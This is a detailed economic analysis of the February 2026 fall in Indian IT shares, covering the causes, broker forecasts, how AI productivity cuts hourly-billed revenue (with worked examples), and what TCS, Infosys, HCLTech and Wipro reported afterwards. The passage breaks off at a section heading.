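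February 2026 was the worst month for Indian IT shares since September 2008, a little over 17 years earlier. The month's fall was the largest in 23 years only for a few days in the middle of the last week. Some writers still repeated the 23-year claim after the final figures were out. PrimeInvestor's *Indian IT Sector*, for example, gave a fall of about 21% and the worst month in 23 years.

### Causes other than AI

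Vinod Nair, head of research at Geojit Investments, put American jobs data first among the causes of the 12 February fall and fear of AI second. US employers had added 130,000 jobs in January and unemployment had slipped to 4.3%, which made the Federal Reserve less likely to cut interest rates soon and so lower the discount rate on shares.

The American jobs data probably explains only a small part of the fall. Expectations about American interest rates affect shares everywhere, but the Nifty 50 lost only 0.6% on the 12th. European shares rose to a record that day and South Korea's main index gained 3.1%, according to Zerodha's *Carnage in IT stocks takes Nifty back to 25,800*. Indian IT is more exposed to the United States than most Indian industries, but a strong American job market is not obviously bad for companies whose clients are American employers. The jobs data also cannot explain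 the falls of 4 and 24 February.

Foreign investors sold a net 169 billion rupees of Indian IT shares in February, the most in seven months. They had sold a record 750 billion rupees' worth during 2025, an average of about 63 billion a month, so February's selling was heavy but continued an existing trend. But Sethuraman reported that foreigners bought a net 226 billion rupees of Indian shares overall that month, the most since September 2024, with capital goods and banks among their favourites.

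This selling surely pushed prices down, but it is unlikely to have been an independent cause. Foreign investors sold even more IT shares in July 2025, and the index did not fall by anything close to a fifth that month. The market value lost in February was also about 35 times the value of the shares they sold. Prices can fall that far on modest sales only if buyers have also become less willing to pay. Foreign investors' reasons for selling IT shares and buying bank shares presumably included AI, so the two causes are hard to separate.

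Slow growth contributed more to the size of the fall. In the year before 4 February, the Nifty IT lost roughly a tenth of its value while the Nifty 50 rose. G Chokkalingam, founder of Equinomics Research, said Indian IT companies were growing at single-digit rates before anyone worried about Claude. Part of the reason was global capability centres, offices that multinationals set up in India to do work themselves that they used to outsource. If the industry had been growing at 12% or 13%, Chokkalingam said, "there would have been no reason to panic".

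That last claim is doubtful as arithmetic, because in the standard formula for a steadily growing company, losing one percentage point of growth lowers the value of a fast-growing company more than that of a slow-growing one. But it makes sense as a point about confidence. A company growing at 12% can lose some work to AI and still grow, and its shareholders have recent evidence that clients want more from it. If a company is growing at only 3% or 4%, a modest loss of work means its revenue shrinks. Growth was already slow before February, so it helps explain why investors were quick to believe the bad news but not why they sold on those particular days.

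The February fall in Indian IT shares mostly did not extend to the rest of the Indian market, which is a useful check on all these explanations. The Nifty 50 fell 0.6% that month, according to the National Stock Exchange's monthly review, *Market Pulse* (Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026). IT companies made up roughly 11% of the index, so a 19% fall in their shares took about two percentage points off it. The other 45 companies must together have gained between 1% and 2%.

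### Brokers and buyers

Jefferies published the gloomiest of the big notes on 23 February. It downgraded six companies, cut its target prices by up to 33%, and said the shares still had further to fall than to rise (Mudgill, 2026, *HCL Tech, Infosys, TCS, LTIM*). Yet it lowered its profit forecasts for the next few years by only 1% to 4%. Almost all of the cut in the targets therefore came from years beyond the forecasts, or from Jefferies' view that investors should pay less for the shares because of the risk. Recent results could do little to change that view, since profit forecasts for nearly every company had risen after the December quarter.

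Jefferies mainly argued that AI would shrink managed services, such as maintaining a client's software, and leave more advice and installation work. Clients can postpone such work in bad times, so revenue would become less steady. The companies would also need different staff. Rediff's *Jefferies downgrades IT, cuts earnings estimates* (2026) reports that in Jefferies' best case, revenue would keep growing at the rate of the past decade. In its worst case, the price investors pay for each rupee of profit would fall by another 30% to 65%.

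JM Financial, an Indian broker, had cut its price targets by up to 44% five days earlier but still recommended buying Infosys (Ritik Raj, 2026, *Infosys, TCS, HCL Tech, other IT stocks*). Citi lowered its targets by 14% to 29% after the Nifty IT index had fallen 19%. It thought clients would need help with AI and that valuations looked reasonable, but noted that they were still higher than those of global peers (*Citi Cuts IT Targets After 19% Nifty IT Fall*). The Citi targets below come from Multibagg, a share-research site.

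| Price in rupees | TCS | Infosys | HCLTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| JM Financial's target, 18 February | 2,960 | 1,660 | – |
| Jefferies' target, 23 February | 2,350 | 1,290 | 1,390 |
| Citi's target, after the 19% fall | 2,500 | 1,440 | 1,460 |
| Market price, 27 February | 2,637 | 1,300 | 1,382 |

The three firms' price targets for TCS range from 11% below the month-end price to 12% above it. All three had the same accounts, yet the gap between their targets is larger than the share's fall over the month.

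CLSA, another broker, thought the panic was overdone. It also cut its target prices for eight companies, but expected all of them except Wipro to do better than the market. Its favourites were Coforge and Persistent Systems, because it expected some mid-sized companies to keep growing quickly despite AI. Persistent's shares were expensive, at more than 50 times its yearly profit, compared with about 19 times for Infosys, according to Whalesbook's *IT Sector Cuts*. Jefferies also liked Coforge, although it calculated that Coforge had the most to lose in the worst case. Coforge was the worst performer in the index that month.

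Investec argued against selling, saying the market was focusing on "a theoretical end state" and ignoring the work needed to reach it. Before AI can do much, clients' old code has to be modernised, their old software replaced and their data put in order, and Investec expected IT companies to win that work. Accenture's managers make a similar argument. It could hold for several years even if the pessimists are right about later profits, which make up most of a share's value.

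Others urged patience but made few predictions. Samir Arora of Helios Capital compared AI with WhatsApp, which disrupted text messages without ending them, but said fear of disruption could hold share prices down. Anish Shah, head of the Mahindra Group, saw "a high degree of overreaction" and recalled earlier predictions that call centres would disappear. Shah has an interest in the matter, since his group includes Tech Mahindra. Motilal Oswal's analysts said there were "no easy answers" on whether AI would eventually make IT services obsolete, and thought that fear might be hard to dispel in the short term.

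On 4 February, Sachin Gupta of Choice Equity Broking, who analyses price charts, told clients to sell whenever the shares rose and expected the index to steady between 34,800 and 35,500. The advice to sell was good, but the index fell below that range on 12 February. Chokkalingam called the fall in the first week of February an overreaction and expected a rebound in the coming months. By early March, when the shares were much cheaper, Chokkalingam thought it made sense to own less of them.

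Indian funds are the most likely buyers of the shares that foreigners sold. Patnaik and colleagues reported that domestic institutions bought a net 384 billion rupees of Indian shares of all kinds in February, their 31st consecutive month of net buying. Much of the money comes from households' fixed monthly payments into mutual funds, which totalled 298 billion rupees in February. The funds have to invest this money regardless of what Anthropic releases.

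The daily figures fit this, though they cover the whole market, not just IT. On 13 February foreigners sold a net 74 billion rupees of shares and domestic institutions bought 56 billion, according to DIPAM's *Market Monitor* (2026), an Indian government bulletin. The Nifty IT opened 5% down that day and recovered most of the loss by the close. On the 24th foreigners sold only 1 billion and domestic institutions bought 32 billion (DIPAM), but the Nifty IT still fell 4.7%.

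## How AI reduces the revenue of a company that sells hours

If AI shortens a job that an Indian IT company bills by the hour, revenue from that job falls unless the company can raise its rate or sell more work. Brokers call this loss AI deflation. Estimates in 2026 ranged from about 3% a year to 40% in total, mostly because forecasters made different assumptions about which work AI affects, who keeps the savings and how soon.

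### Rates, wages and the staff pyramid

Besides paying Indian wages, the companies keep costs down by putting many junior engineers under a few senior ones. Suppose a team of 100 has 70 junior engineers who each cost the company $25,000 a year, 25 mid-level engineers at $50,000 and five senior engineers at $100,000. (These invented figures include overheads such as office space.) The team costs $3.5 million a year. If each person bills 2,000 hours at an average of $25, the client pays $5.0 million and the company makes $1.5 million.

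Small changes in the team have a large effect on that profit. Replacing ten juniors with ten mid-level engineers would raise costs by $250,000 and cut profit by a sixth. Utilisation, the share of staff time that clients pay for, matters even more. If ten of the 100 have no client for the year, the company still has to pay them, so it loses $500,000 of revenue and a third of its profit. ICRA, an Indian credit-rating agency, expected companies to adjust both the mix of staff and utilisation to keep operating margins at 22% to 23% through the year to March 2027. The invented team's margin is higher, at 30%, because it has no sales force or head office to pay for.

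For about three decades these companies grew by adding engineers, but the link between revenue and headcount was weakening before the selloff. According to Zerodha, HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, told analysts in autumn 2025 that revenue had grown by 4% to 5% over a couple of years while headcount had not grown.

### The work that AI does best

Indian IT companies write new applications, maintain and test old ones, run servers and networks, and install large business software such as SAP's. They also answer support requests from clients' staff and do office work such as processing claims and invoices.

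AI agents are best at writing, testing and fixing code, partly because they can run the code, check the result and try again. Rediff reported that the maintenance work Jefferies expected to shrink brings in 22% to 45% of revenue, depending on the company. Application work also has high margins, according to analysts in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI push raises analyst concerns over Indian IT services revenues* (2026), so losing it reduces profit more than losing the same amount of other revenue. By December, the investment bank Nomura had found the largest price cuts in application development, maintenance and infrastructure, according to WebIndia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026).

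Modernising COBOL, the work that alarmed investors on 23 February, is a much smaller part of the business. Sharekhan (2026), a broker that recommended buying nearly all of these shares, counted 800 million lines of COBOL still in use. At $7 a line, modernising them all would cost $5.6 billion. That one-off, worldwide sum is only about 2% of India's IT exports, which Zerodha puts at $250 billion or more. Installing business software packages matters more, bringing in 10% to 15% of Indian IT revenue by Sharekhan's estimate. Sharekhan also reported Palantir's claim that it can do in days what took large outsourced teams months.

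Agents find it harder to connect the many systems that a large company runs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a test called SaaSBench, in which agents still had difficulty setting up and integrating such systems. Clients also want somebody to take responsibility for mistakes. Sharekhan gives the example of Air Canada, which a tribunal ordered to honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised. Unlike a plugin, an IT company offers a promise of service and compensation for failures.

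AI's effect on outsourced office work is mixed. Sharekhan thought employees could now set up some routines themselves that used to take an outside team three to six months. But about a tenth of Tech Mahindra's business-process outsourcing is now helping technology companies build and tune AI models.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the best available measure of how much paid work AI can do. It is the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

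With a success rate of 41%, AI can replace less than 41% of the staff, because someone has to check which results are good. Suppose a company gives every project to the agent first, spends a tenth of the usual hours checking the result, and has people redo the failures from scratch. If all projects are the same size, a success rate of 2.5% adds 7.5% to the hours, while a rate of 41.3% saves 31%. The saving on typical Indian IT work is probably smaller, because freelance projects are more self-contained than work such as maintaining a bank's payment system. Still, the agents went from adding hours to saving them within about a year, and the February selloff came early in that year.

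### A worked example

Suppose AI raises the hypothetical team's hourly output by 25%. The same work now takes 160,000 hours instead of 200,000, so 80 people can do it. The company's revenue then depends on its contract.

| | Before AI | Time-and-materials contract | Fixed-price contract, half the saving passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Revenue | $5.0 million | $4.0 million | $4.5 million |
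| Staff costs | $3.5 million | $2.8 million | $2.8 million |
| AI costs | – | – | $0.1 million |
| Profit | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |
| Extra work needed to restore revenue | – | 25% | 11% |

Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for 20% fewer hours and saves $1.0 million. The supplier's revenue and profit both fall by 20%. This assumes that the client pays for the AI tools; if the supplier pays, its profit is $1.1 million. To bring revenue from $4.0 million back to $5.0 million, the supplier has to sell 25% more work.

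Under a fixed-price contract, revenue stays at $5.0 million until renewal, while profit rises to $2.1 million. At renewal, the client asks for a share of the saving. If it gets half, as the table assumes, revenue is 10% lower than before AI but profit is slightly higher.

That result depends on how much of the saving the client can take. Profit stays above $1.5 million as long as the client gets less than 60%. Jayesh Sanghrajka, Infosys's finance chief, expected productivity gains to go "largely" to clients because competition had intensified, which suggests a share above half. Vijayakumar's rough figures for HCLTech resemble those in the time-and-materials column. He estimated that a deal once worth $100 million was now worth perhaps $80 million, and that winning back the difference took at least 25% to 30% more effort.

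The table also assumes that the company stops paying the 20 people it no longer needs, or finds them other clients. If it keeps them without work, profit on time-and-materials drops to $0.5 million. The 20 may all be juniors, since Vijayakumar said that automation was taking over some entry-level work. Juniors cost less than the average engineer, so the fixed-price team would then make $1.4 million, a little less than before AI.

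Companies are looking for ways to charge that do not depend on hours. Infosys has mentioned charging per small team or per result. Tech Mahindra has proposed "service tokens", each of which buys a defined piece of a process, such as one step in paying suppliers, whether a person or an AI agent does the work. Sharekhan describes a team of ten engineers and 20 agents that charges for 30 units. That would be very profitable, since an extra agent costs little to run. But under any of these pricing methods, a supplier can keep the saving only if competitors do not undercut it. HCLTech said in the spring that it had walked away from at least $1 billion of deals that made no sense for it, and other suppliers may have accepted them.

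### How much revenue brokers expect AI to remove

In the table below, the 40% figure comes from Free Press Journal, Jefferies' worst case from Rediff, and Nomura's figure from WebIndia123. The HCLTech figure is Vijayakumar's, as quoted by Zerodha. *AI Disruption Risks for IT Firms* (2026) is the source for the broker Kotak Institutional Equities, Business Today's *Infosys, TCS, HCL Tech, Wipro, Coforge, Tech M* (2026) for Nirmal Bang, and Times of Oman's *India IT faces uncertain demand environments from GenAI-led deflation and geopolitics* (2026) for JPMorgan.

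| Forecaster | When (2026) | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed strategists | February | Up to 40% | Revenue, with no period given |
| Jefferies, worst case | February | 3 points a year for five years, then no growth | Revenue growth |
| Sharekhan | March | 3%, or 1.5–2% after new AI work | A company that cuts prices by 10% on 30% of its revenue |
| HCLTech | Spring | 2–3% a year | Its own revenue |
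| Kotak | June | 3–3.5% a year for three years | Industry revenue |
| Nirmal Bang | June | From 30.9% to 27.2% by 2028 | IT services' share of all IT spending |
| JPMorgan | June | Growth of 3–4% instead of 7–8% | Large companies, all causes |
| Nomura | December | 3–4% in the year to March 2027, then easing | Industry revenue |

The 40% figure is the weakest of these because it has no named source, method or date. Kotak's estimate adds up to a loss of 9% to 10% over three years. At that rate, revenue from existing work would take 14 to 17 years to fall by 40%. For revenue to fall that far quickly, output per hour would have to rise by two-thirds across all the companies' work, and clients would have to keep the whole saving. Vijayakumar also cited 40%, but as the share of the industry that AI might disrupt. He expected that share to shrink by 3% to 5% a year for a few years, which is at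 most 2% of the industry's total revenue each year.

Sharekhan's estimate that a 10% price cut on 30% of revenue would reduce total revenue by 3% doesn't account for timing. The full loss comes only after every contract has come up for renewal, and Sharekhan itself says these contracts run for three to five years. If a quarter of them come up each year, the loss is about 0.75% of revenue a year, much less than Kotak expects. Larger price cuts would close the gap. Nomura found that clients were now getting savings of 25% to 40%, but they already got discounts of 15% to 25% at renewal before AI, so AI has added perhaps 10 to 15 percentage points.

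In its note, Nirmal Bang put the increase in developers' output at 5.8 to 8 times but said clients were budgeting for compression of only about 20%. One explanation for the gap is that writing code is a small part of most projects. If it takes a quarter of the hours and AI makes it six times as fast, the project needs only 21% fewer hours, because people still have to agree what to build, check it and get approval to install it. The companies' revenue could also keep growing while their share of IT spending shrinks. If the share fell as Nirmal Bang expects over two years while total spending grew by 10% a year, spending on IT services would still rise by about 3% a year.

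The four-point gap between the old and new growth rates in JPMorgan's forecast reflects geopolitical uncertainty and clients' spending on cloud computing as well as AI deflation, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI alone. The industry had grown by only 2% to 3% a year for three years, and JPMorgan was mainly dropping its expectation of a recovery. It described AI deflation as "still only in Year 2" and feared that growth might not recover until the year to March 2030.

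Kotak's figure looks the most useful because it covers a stated period and names a cause, and HCLTech and Nomura both gave similar figures. It could be too low, though. Kotak published it in June, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and warned that faster progress in software would increase the risk. Malo and colleagues calculate that the length of software tasks that leading agents complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. Three years at that pace would bring more than eight further doublings. But Kotak also thought the cost of running the best models might slow their adoption.

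Even a loss of 10% would not by itself justify February's 19.5% fall in the Nifty IT. The formula for valuing a steadily growing company, with a discount rate of 8% and growth of 4%, gives a loss of about 13% of the company's value if growth drops by three points for five years and then recovers. If growth stops for good after those five years instead of recovering, as in Jefferies' worst case, the company loses almost half its value.

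### Nomura's case for a return to growth

Nomura thinks growth will come back. Its December outlook said that the idea of AI making IT companies obsolete was overblown and that AI was likely to be a "net growth driver", according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI से IT कंपनियों को खतरा नहीं* (2026). Nomura expects deflation to start easing within two to three quarters, because most of the business has already been through one round of price cuts. It also expects AI-related work to grow from about 10% of revenue to between 15% and 20% by March 2028.

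Whether AI reaches 15% or 20% of revenue can determine whether a company grows. Suppose a company has revenue of 100, with 90 from older work and 10 from AI, and the older work shrinks to 85 by March 2028. If AI then makes up 15% of revenue, the total is still 100, even though AI work has grown by half. If AI makes up 20%, the total is about 106. Companies also have some freedom in what they label as AI work, so part of a rising share may be relabelled older work.

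HCLTech's targets suggest a slower recovery. In the spring, its advanced AI services brought in $155 million a quarter, just under 5% of revenue, and Vijayakumar hoped they would grow by 25% to 30% a year. That would add a little over one percentage point to growth in the first year, while AI deflation would subtract two to three. If both rates hold at the middle of their ranges, the yearly gain from the new work would first exceed the yearly loss in the fourth year, which ends in March 2030. CLSA gave the same date for the whole industry, according to WebIndia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026).

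Others doubt that the price cuts are nearly over. Systematix thought they could deepen as models become more efficient, according to WebIndia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). In August, Kotak expected losses on existing work to outweigh new AI work in the near to medium term, according to *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026). However, The Tribune's *IT services growth to stay range bound at 3 per cent* reported that Kotak has also called the deflation "cyclical, not secular" and expected it to last two to three years. Nomura's reasoning would be right if AI had improved once and then stopped, but a client who renews in 2029 will compare the price with what that year's models can do, and may ask for another cut.

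### Whether cheaper software brings enough extra work

In the longer term, these companies could gain if clients buy more software work as it gets cheaper, as banks may do with COBOL. Cognizant used AI to rebuild a transport-management platform for the logistics firm Odyssey, at a net saving of 37% over the usual method. Systematix expects cheaper AI models to bring in new projects too, and thinks new demand will outpace the price cuts in the long term.

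Revenue stays level only if the number of jobs rises by a larger percentage than the price falls. In the worked example, the time-and-materials client pays 20% less for a finished job, so the company needs 25% more jobs. If every project became 37% cheaper, as Odyssey's did, the company would need 59% more.

Suppliers as a group can grow only if clients also increase their budgets. The broker Equirus, cited in *IT Services Growth Soft on Delayed Client Spending* (2026), found that most clients were paying for AI out of savings instead of bigger budgets. If the client in the example spends its whole saving of $1.0 million on new projects with the same supplier, the supplier's revenue only returns to $5.0 million. If 40% of the saving goes on AI usage fees and cloud computing instead, revenue recovers to only $4.6 million. CLSA found no evidence that large companies had cut their IT-services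 budgets much because of AI, and reported healthy growth in orders. But many of those orders came from clients who wanted to save money or use fewer suppliers, so the companies that won them were often taking work from other suppliers.

The IT companies also have to win the extra work. Clients could instead give it to their own offices in India, to an AI company's services business, or to a few employees with a coding agent. If the IT companies win only half of the extra work, demand in the worked example has to rise by 50% instead of 25%. In a McKinsey survey cited by Malo and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the tool with coding agents. This could help or hurt Indian IT companies, which earn money both from building software for clients and from installing software that clients buy. Nandan Nilekani,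 Infosys's chairman, thinks the advantage is moving towards building.

History gives the optimists some support. Sharekhan points out that IT-services revenue kept growing through cloud computing and earlier office automation, though both were supposed to shrink it. It also says that American companies built 35% to 40% of their own software in the 1990s but build only 14% today, because their in-house projects kept disappointing them. The evidence from AI so far is less encouraging. Malo and colleagues describe two studies in which cheaper production did not bring enough new demand to match. Demirer and others found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use, and Demirci and others found weaker demand for freelance work that is easy to automate.

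Some new work comes from the AI boom. A technology company gave HCLTech a contract worth more than $100 million to help build and run AI data centres. TCS plans one gigawatt of its own data-centre capacity, while all of India had about 1.4 gigawatts in early 2026. This revenue depends on AI companies continuing to spend heavily, not on software getting cheaper.

The hardest condition to meet is that demand must keep rising for as long as the models keep improving. If output per hour rises by 25% once, clients have to buy 25% more work to keep the number of paid hours the same. If it rises by 25% every year, they have to buy nearly twice as much work after three years and about three times as much after five. Clients may well want that much software, but they are less likely to keep paying for it by the hour.

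## What Indian IT companies have reported since

Most brokers expected AI to take about 3% a year off the revenue of Indian IT companies. Three quarterly reports now allow a first check of that estimate. Revenue at the four largest companies has neither collapsed nor grown much since February. Infosys has cut its forecast twice, while HCLTech has raised the bottom of its forecast range.

### Growth, margins and new contracts

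The growth rates below are in constant currency, which removes exchange-rate effects. Unlike organic growth rates, they include acquired businesses. The March-quarter figures come from TCS (2026) and Infosys' *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%*, and the June-quarter figures come from TCS (2026) and Infosys (2026). The September-quarter figures come from Infosys (2026), Dhruvaraj's *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion* (2026) and EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). The margins for HCLTech and Wipro come from two reports by the news agency IANS, *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21 pc to Rs 5,132 crore* (2026) and *Wipro Q2 net profit falls to Rs 3,200 crore* (2026).

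| Company and quarter (2026) | Growth on previous quarter | Growth on year | Operating margin | New contracts | Employees | Growth forecast, year to March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS, March | 1.2% | −0.6% | 25.3% | $12.0 billion | 584,519 | – |
| TCS, June | 0.4% | 3.2% | 24.0% | $9.5 billion | 593,798 | – |
| TCS, September | 0.5% | About 2.8% | 24.0% | $9.6 billion | 598,056 | – |
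| Infosys, March | −1.3% | 4.1% | 20.9% | $3.2 billion | – | 1.5–3.5% |
| Infosys, June | 1.0% | 2.4% | 21.1% | $3.6 billion | 328,062 | 1.5–3.0% |
| Infosys, September | 1.2% | 1.5% | 21.0% | $5.2 billion | 332,542 | 1–2% |
| HCLTech, September | 2.3% | 2.6% | 18.2% | $3.3 billion | 6,450 added | 2.5–4% |
| Wipro, September | 0.0% | 0.6% | 16.5% | $2.6 billion | 6,716 fewer | −1.5% to 0.5%, December quarter only |

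TCS's yearly growth in September is an estimate based on its growth in each region. The contract figures are not comparable between companies. For example, Infosys counts only large deals, while Wipro counts all bookings, of which only $674 million were large deals.

TCS's yearly growth looks erratic because of its home market. Revenue in India fell 28.6% in the year to March, which accounts for all of the company's 2.4% decline that year. Outside India, yearly growth was roughly 1.5% in the March quarter, 2% in the June quarter and 2.5% in the September quarter. Growth in this larger part of the business therefore increased slightly in the months when investors expected AI to slow it, although some of the growth came from two companies TCS had bought, Coastal Cloud and ListEngage.

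Growth at Infosys slowed. Its revenue grew 1.9% in the six months to September, and its full-year forecast of 1% to 2% implies growth of roughly 0% to 2% in the second half. The existing business may be growing even more slowly, because Infosys's goodwill and other intangible assets rose by $466 million in the June quarter, which usually means a company has bought another.

HCLTech did best of the four companies in the autumn. It raised the lower end of its 1% to 4% forecast for FY27 revenue growth to 2.5% after signing 35% more new business than in the June quarter, according to *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21% YoY, narrows FY27 revenue guidance* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

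Margins mostly held up or improved, which Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, attributed partly to AI-led productivity. The weak rupee probably contributed more. Infosys's September revenue rose 10.7% in rupees but only 1.5% in constant currency, so the same foreign sales brought in about 9% more rupees than a year earlier. If a company's rupee costs equal 40% of its revenue, a shift of that size adds about three percentage points to its margin, before any currency hedging. TCS's margin still fell by 1.2 points over the year. Pay rises and spending on AI explain some of that, but one would not expect a fall if the company were keeping the savings from AI for itself.

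### What AI revenue includes

Three of the four companies publish their AI revenue, but they measure it differently. TCS reports an annualized figure, which rose from $2.3 billion in the March quarter to $2.6 billion in the June quarter and $3.1 billion in the September quarter. Infosys reports AI's share of its revenue, which rose from 8.2% in the June quarter to 10.5% in the September quarter. HCLTech reports revenue from what it calls advanced AI, which was $219 million in the September quarter, up 78% from a year earlier.

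Neither TCS nor Infosys defined AI revenue in its June results, and the deals they promote as AI work are broad. TCS presented its $800 million contract with SKF, a Swedish bearing maker, as an AI-led transformation. The contract also covers SKF's servers, applications, data and network connections, which an IT company would have run for a client ten years ago without calling it AI work. If TCS counts all of that as AI revenue, the figure is a poor measure of demand for AI.

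The published figures allow a rough split between AI revenue and all other revenue. The totals below for TCS and HCLTech use constant-currency growth, and HCLTech's start from the rounded revenue of $3.7 billion given in HCLTech (2026).

| Revenue, $ million | June quarter | September quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infosys, AI | 417 | 540 | +123 |
| Infosys, everything else | 4,665 | 4,605 | −60 |
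| TCS, AI | 650 | 775 | +125 |
| TCS, everything else | 6,974 | 6,887 | −87 |
| HCLTech, advanced AI | 171 | 219 | +48 |
| HCLTech, everything else | 3,445 | 3,480 | +35 |

Non-AI revenue at Infosys and TCS fell by a little over 1% in three months. At that rate, it would fall by about 5% in a year, more than the 3% to 3.5% that the broker Kotak expected from AI deflation.

But the split doesn't measure deflation, because work can move from one line to the other. Suppose a client pays $10 million a year for software maintenance and renews at $8 million, with AI agents doing part of the job. If the supplier now books the contract as AI work, its AI revenue rises by $8 million and its other revenue falls by $10 million, but only the $2 million fall in its total revenue is deflation. Infosys's renewal with Mercedes-Benz could be an example. Infosys has run the carmaker's data centres for years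 and will now move them to what it calls an AI-led operating model.

Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) asked whether the AI business was new demand or was replacing traditional services. Much of it appears to have replaced traditional services at Infosys and TCS, because their combined AI revenue rose by $248 million while their combined total revenue rose by only about $100 million.

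HCLTech's results give more support to the optimistic view. At an annual rate, its advanced AI revenue was $620 million in the March quarter, according to HCLTech (2026), and $876 million in the September quarter. It grew 41% in six months, when the chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, had hoped for 25% to 30% in a year. The extra quarterly revenue equals nearly 2% of the company's total, while AI deflation at the rate he estimated would have removed 1% to 1.5% over the same six months. The full-year result is less impressive, because the increase in AI revenue roughly equals the company's entire growth, which means its older business was about flat.

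### Prices at renewal

Infosys gave the clearest evidence of price cuts. When it lowered its forecast in October, its finance chief, Jayesh Sanghrajka, blamed softer volumes and pricing pressure, which he put down to "competitive intensity and higher demand on productivity" (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*). Higher demand on productivity is, in effect, AI deflation.

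TCS described a milder version two weeks earlier. Dhruvaraj reported that its prices were broadly stable overall and that AI work earned a higher margin than the company's average. Productivity gains were reducing revenue, but new work was making up for it in some sectors. TCS said this new work included modernising old systems and vendor consolidation, in which a client gives one supplier the work that several used to share. In the March quarter, it took over all the consumer IT systems of a British telecoms operator from a group of suppliers. When TCS wins such work, other suppliers lose it, which may be part of what Sanghrajka meant by competition.

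In the spring TCS renewed contracts with the retailer Marks & Spencer and, for five years, with the airport-services company Swissport. *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that Infosys renewed one contract worth $1 billion in the September quarter. The announcements don't mention what these clients paid before, so readers can't tell a renewal at 25% less from one at full price. They do show that large clients are still signing for several years. A client that expected agents to replace its IT supplier by 2028 would presumably have asked for a shorter contract or a clause that let it leave.

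Infosys also won a new seven-year contract worth more than $2 billion. Salil Parekh, the chief executive, expects it to add more than one percentage point to growth in the next financial year. Infosys forecasts growth of only 1% to 2% this year, so one client's decision can affect its growth rate as much as several months of AI deflation.

The move from billing by the hour to payment by result is much harder to see. TCS reported growing demand for contracts that deliver business outcomes, and its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, called new deals with Porsche and the American retailer Best Buy "a new category of transformation partnerships". If payment by result were already a large part of the business, revenue should be growing faster than the workforce, because the company would earn the same fee with fewer people. But between March and September TCS's headcount grew faster than its revenue,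 rising 2.3% while revenue rose 0.9%.

### Hiring, job cuts and training

That rise in headcount runs counter to the expectation that mass layoffs would follow the selloff. TCS made its big round of job cuts before the selloff. In the September quarter of 2025, it set aside 11.35 billion rupees for a restructuring that affected more than 12,000 employees, according to AlphaStreet. Its headcount started to rise again in the March quarter of 2026, after two quarters of decline (Bizz Buzz's *TCS delivers resilient Q4* (2026)), and by September it had added more people than the restructuring affected.

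Much of the hiring is of new graduates, whose work many people expected AI to take first. Graduates made up 6,136 of the 6,450 people HCLTech added in the September quarter. Infosys hired 8,000 graduates in the same quarter, and plans to hire about 20,000 in the year. Its headcount rose by only 4,480, so the rest of its workforce must have shrunk by about 3,500.

One reason to hire graduates is that putting more juniors on each team lowers costs, which can protect a company's margin when its prices are under pressure. AI tools may make that easier if they let a beginner do work that used to need five years' experience. The graduates may also not have much client work yet. Infosys reported soft volumes in the quarter it hired them, and new recruits usually train for months before a client pays for their time.

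Wipro is the exception. It had 6,716 fewer employees at the end of September than at the end of June, while its revenue was flat. A company can shrink this fast without layoffs if it stops replacing people who leave. At Infosys, for example, 12.7% of employees, or about 42,000 people, left over the past year. The drop at Wipro could reflect AI, a lack of work or cost-cutting. The midpoint of its forecast for the December quarter is a fall in revenue, which is consistent with all three.

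TCS reported that its employees spent 69 million hours on training in the year to March, an average of about 118 hours each. By its own count, more than 270,000 of them had higher-level AI skills. These figures don't show whether clients will pay more for these employees' work.

### Partnerships with AI companies

Infosys's partnership with Anthropic, announced on 17 February, helped change investors' views, because Anthropic, whose plugins had frightened them, now seemed to want Infosys's help in reaching large clients.

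The partnership was soon one of several. By July, Parekh said Infosys had partnerships with all the leading AI companies. Under the one with OpenAI, Infosys will install the coding agent Codex for clients who want to modernise old code, automate code review or look for security holes. Parekh told analysts in October that Infosys's own software lets clients switch between models and keep down the cost of using them. It makes sense for an IT company to sell this, because Anthropic and OpenAI have no reason to help clients use less of their products or move to a rival's.

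TCS agreed to expand its partnership with Anthropic in the June quarter. It will set up a business unit devoted to Claude, get early access to new models, and give Claude to 50,000 staff, about 8% of its workforce, in engineering, finance, law, marketing and sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called India the company's second-largest market. TCS also has an agreement to build data-centre capacity in India for OpenAI, starting at 100 megawatts, and another with the French company Mistral. Wipro says its partnerships with Anthropic and Google have brought in AI work and saved it money.

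The partnerships make it easier for the companies to do AI work, but give each of them little advantage over the others. If TCS, Infosys and Wipro can all use Claude, a client can ask each for a price that assumes the same savings. The partnerships may therefore bring price cuts sooner, as well as new work.

TCS also started a unit that helps multinationals set up and run global capability centres, even though these offices have been taking work from Indian IT companies. TCS seems to have decided that if clients are going to open these centres anyway, it would rather be paid to help.

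### The shares from March to the autumn

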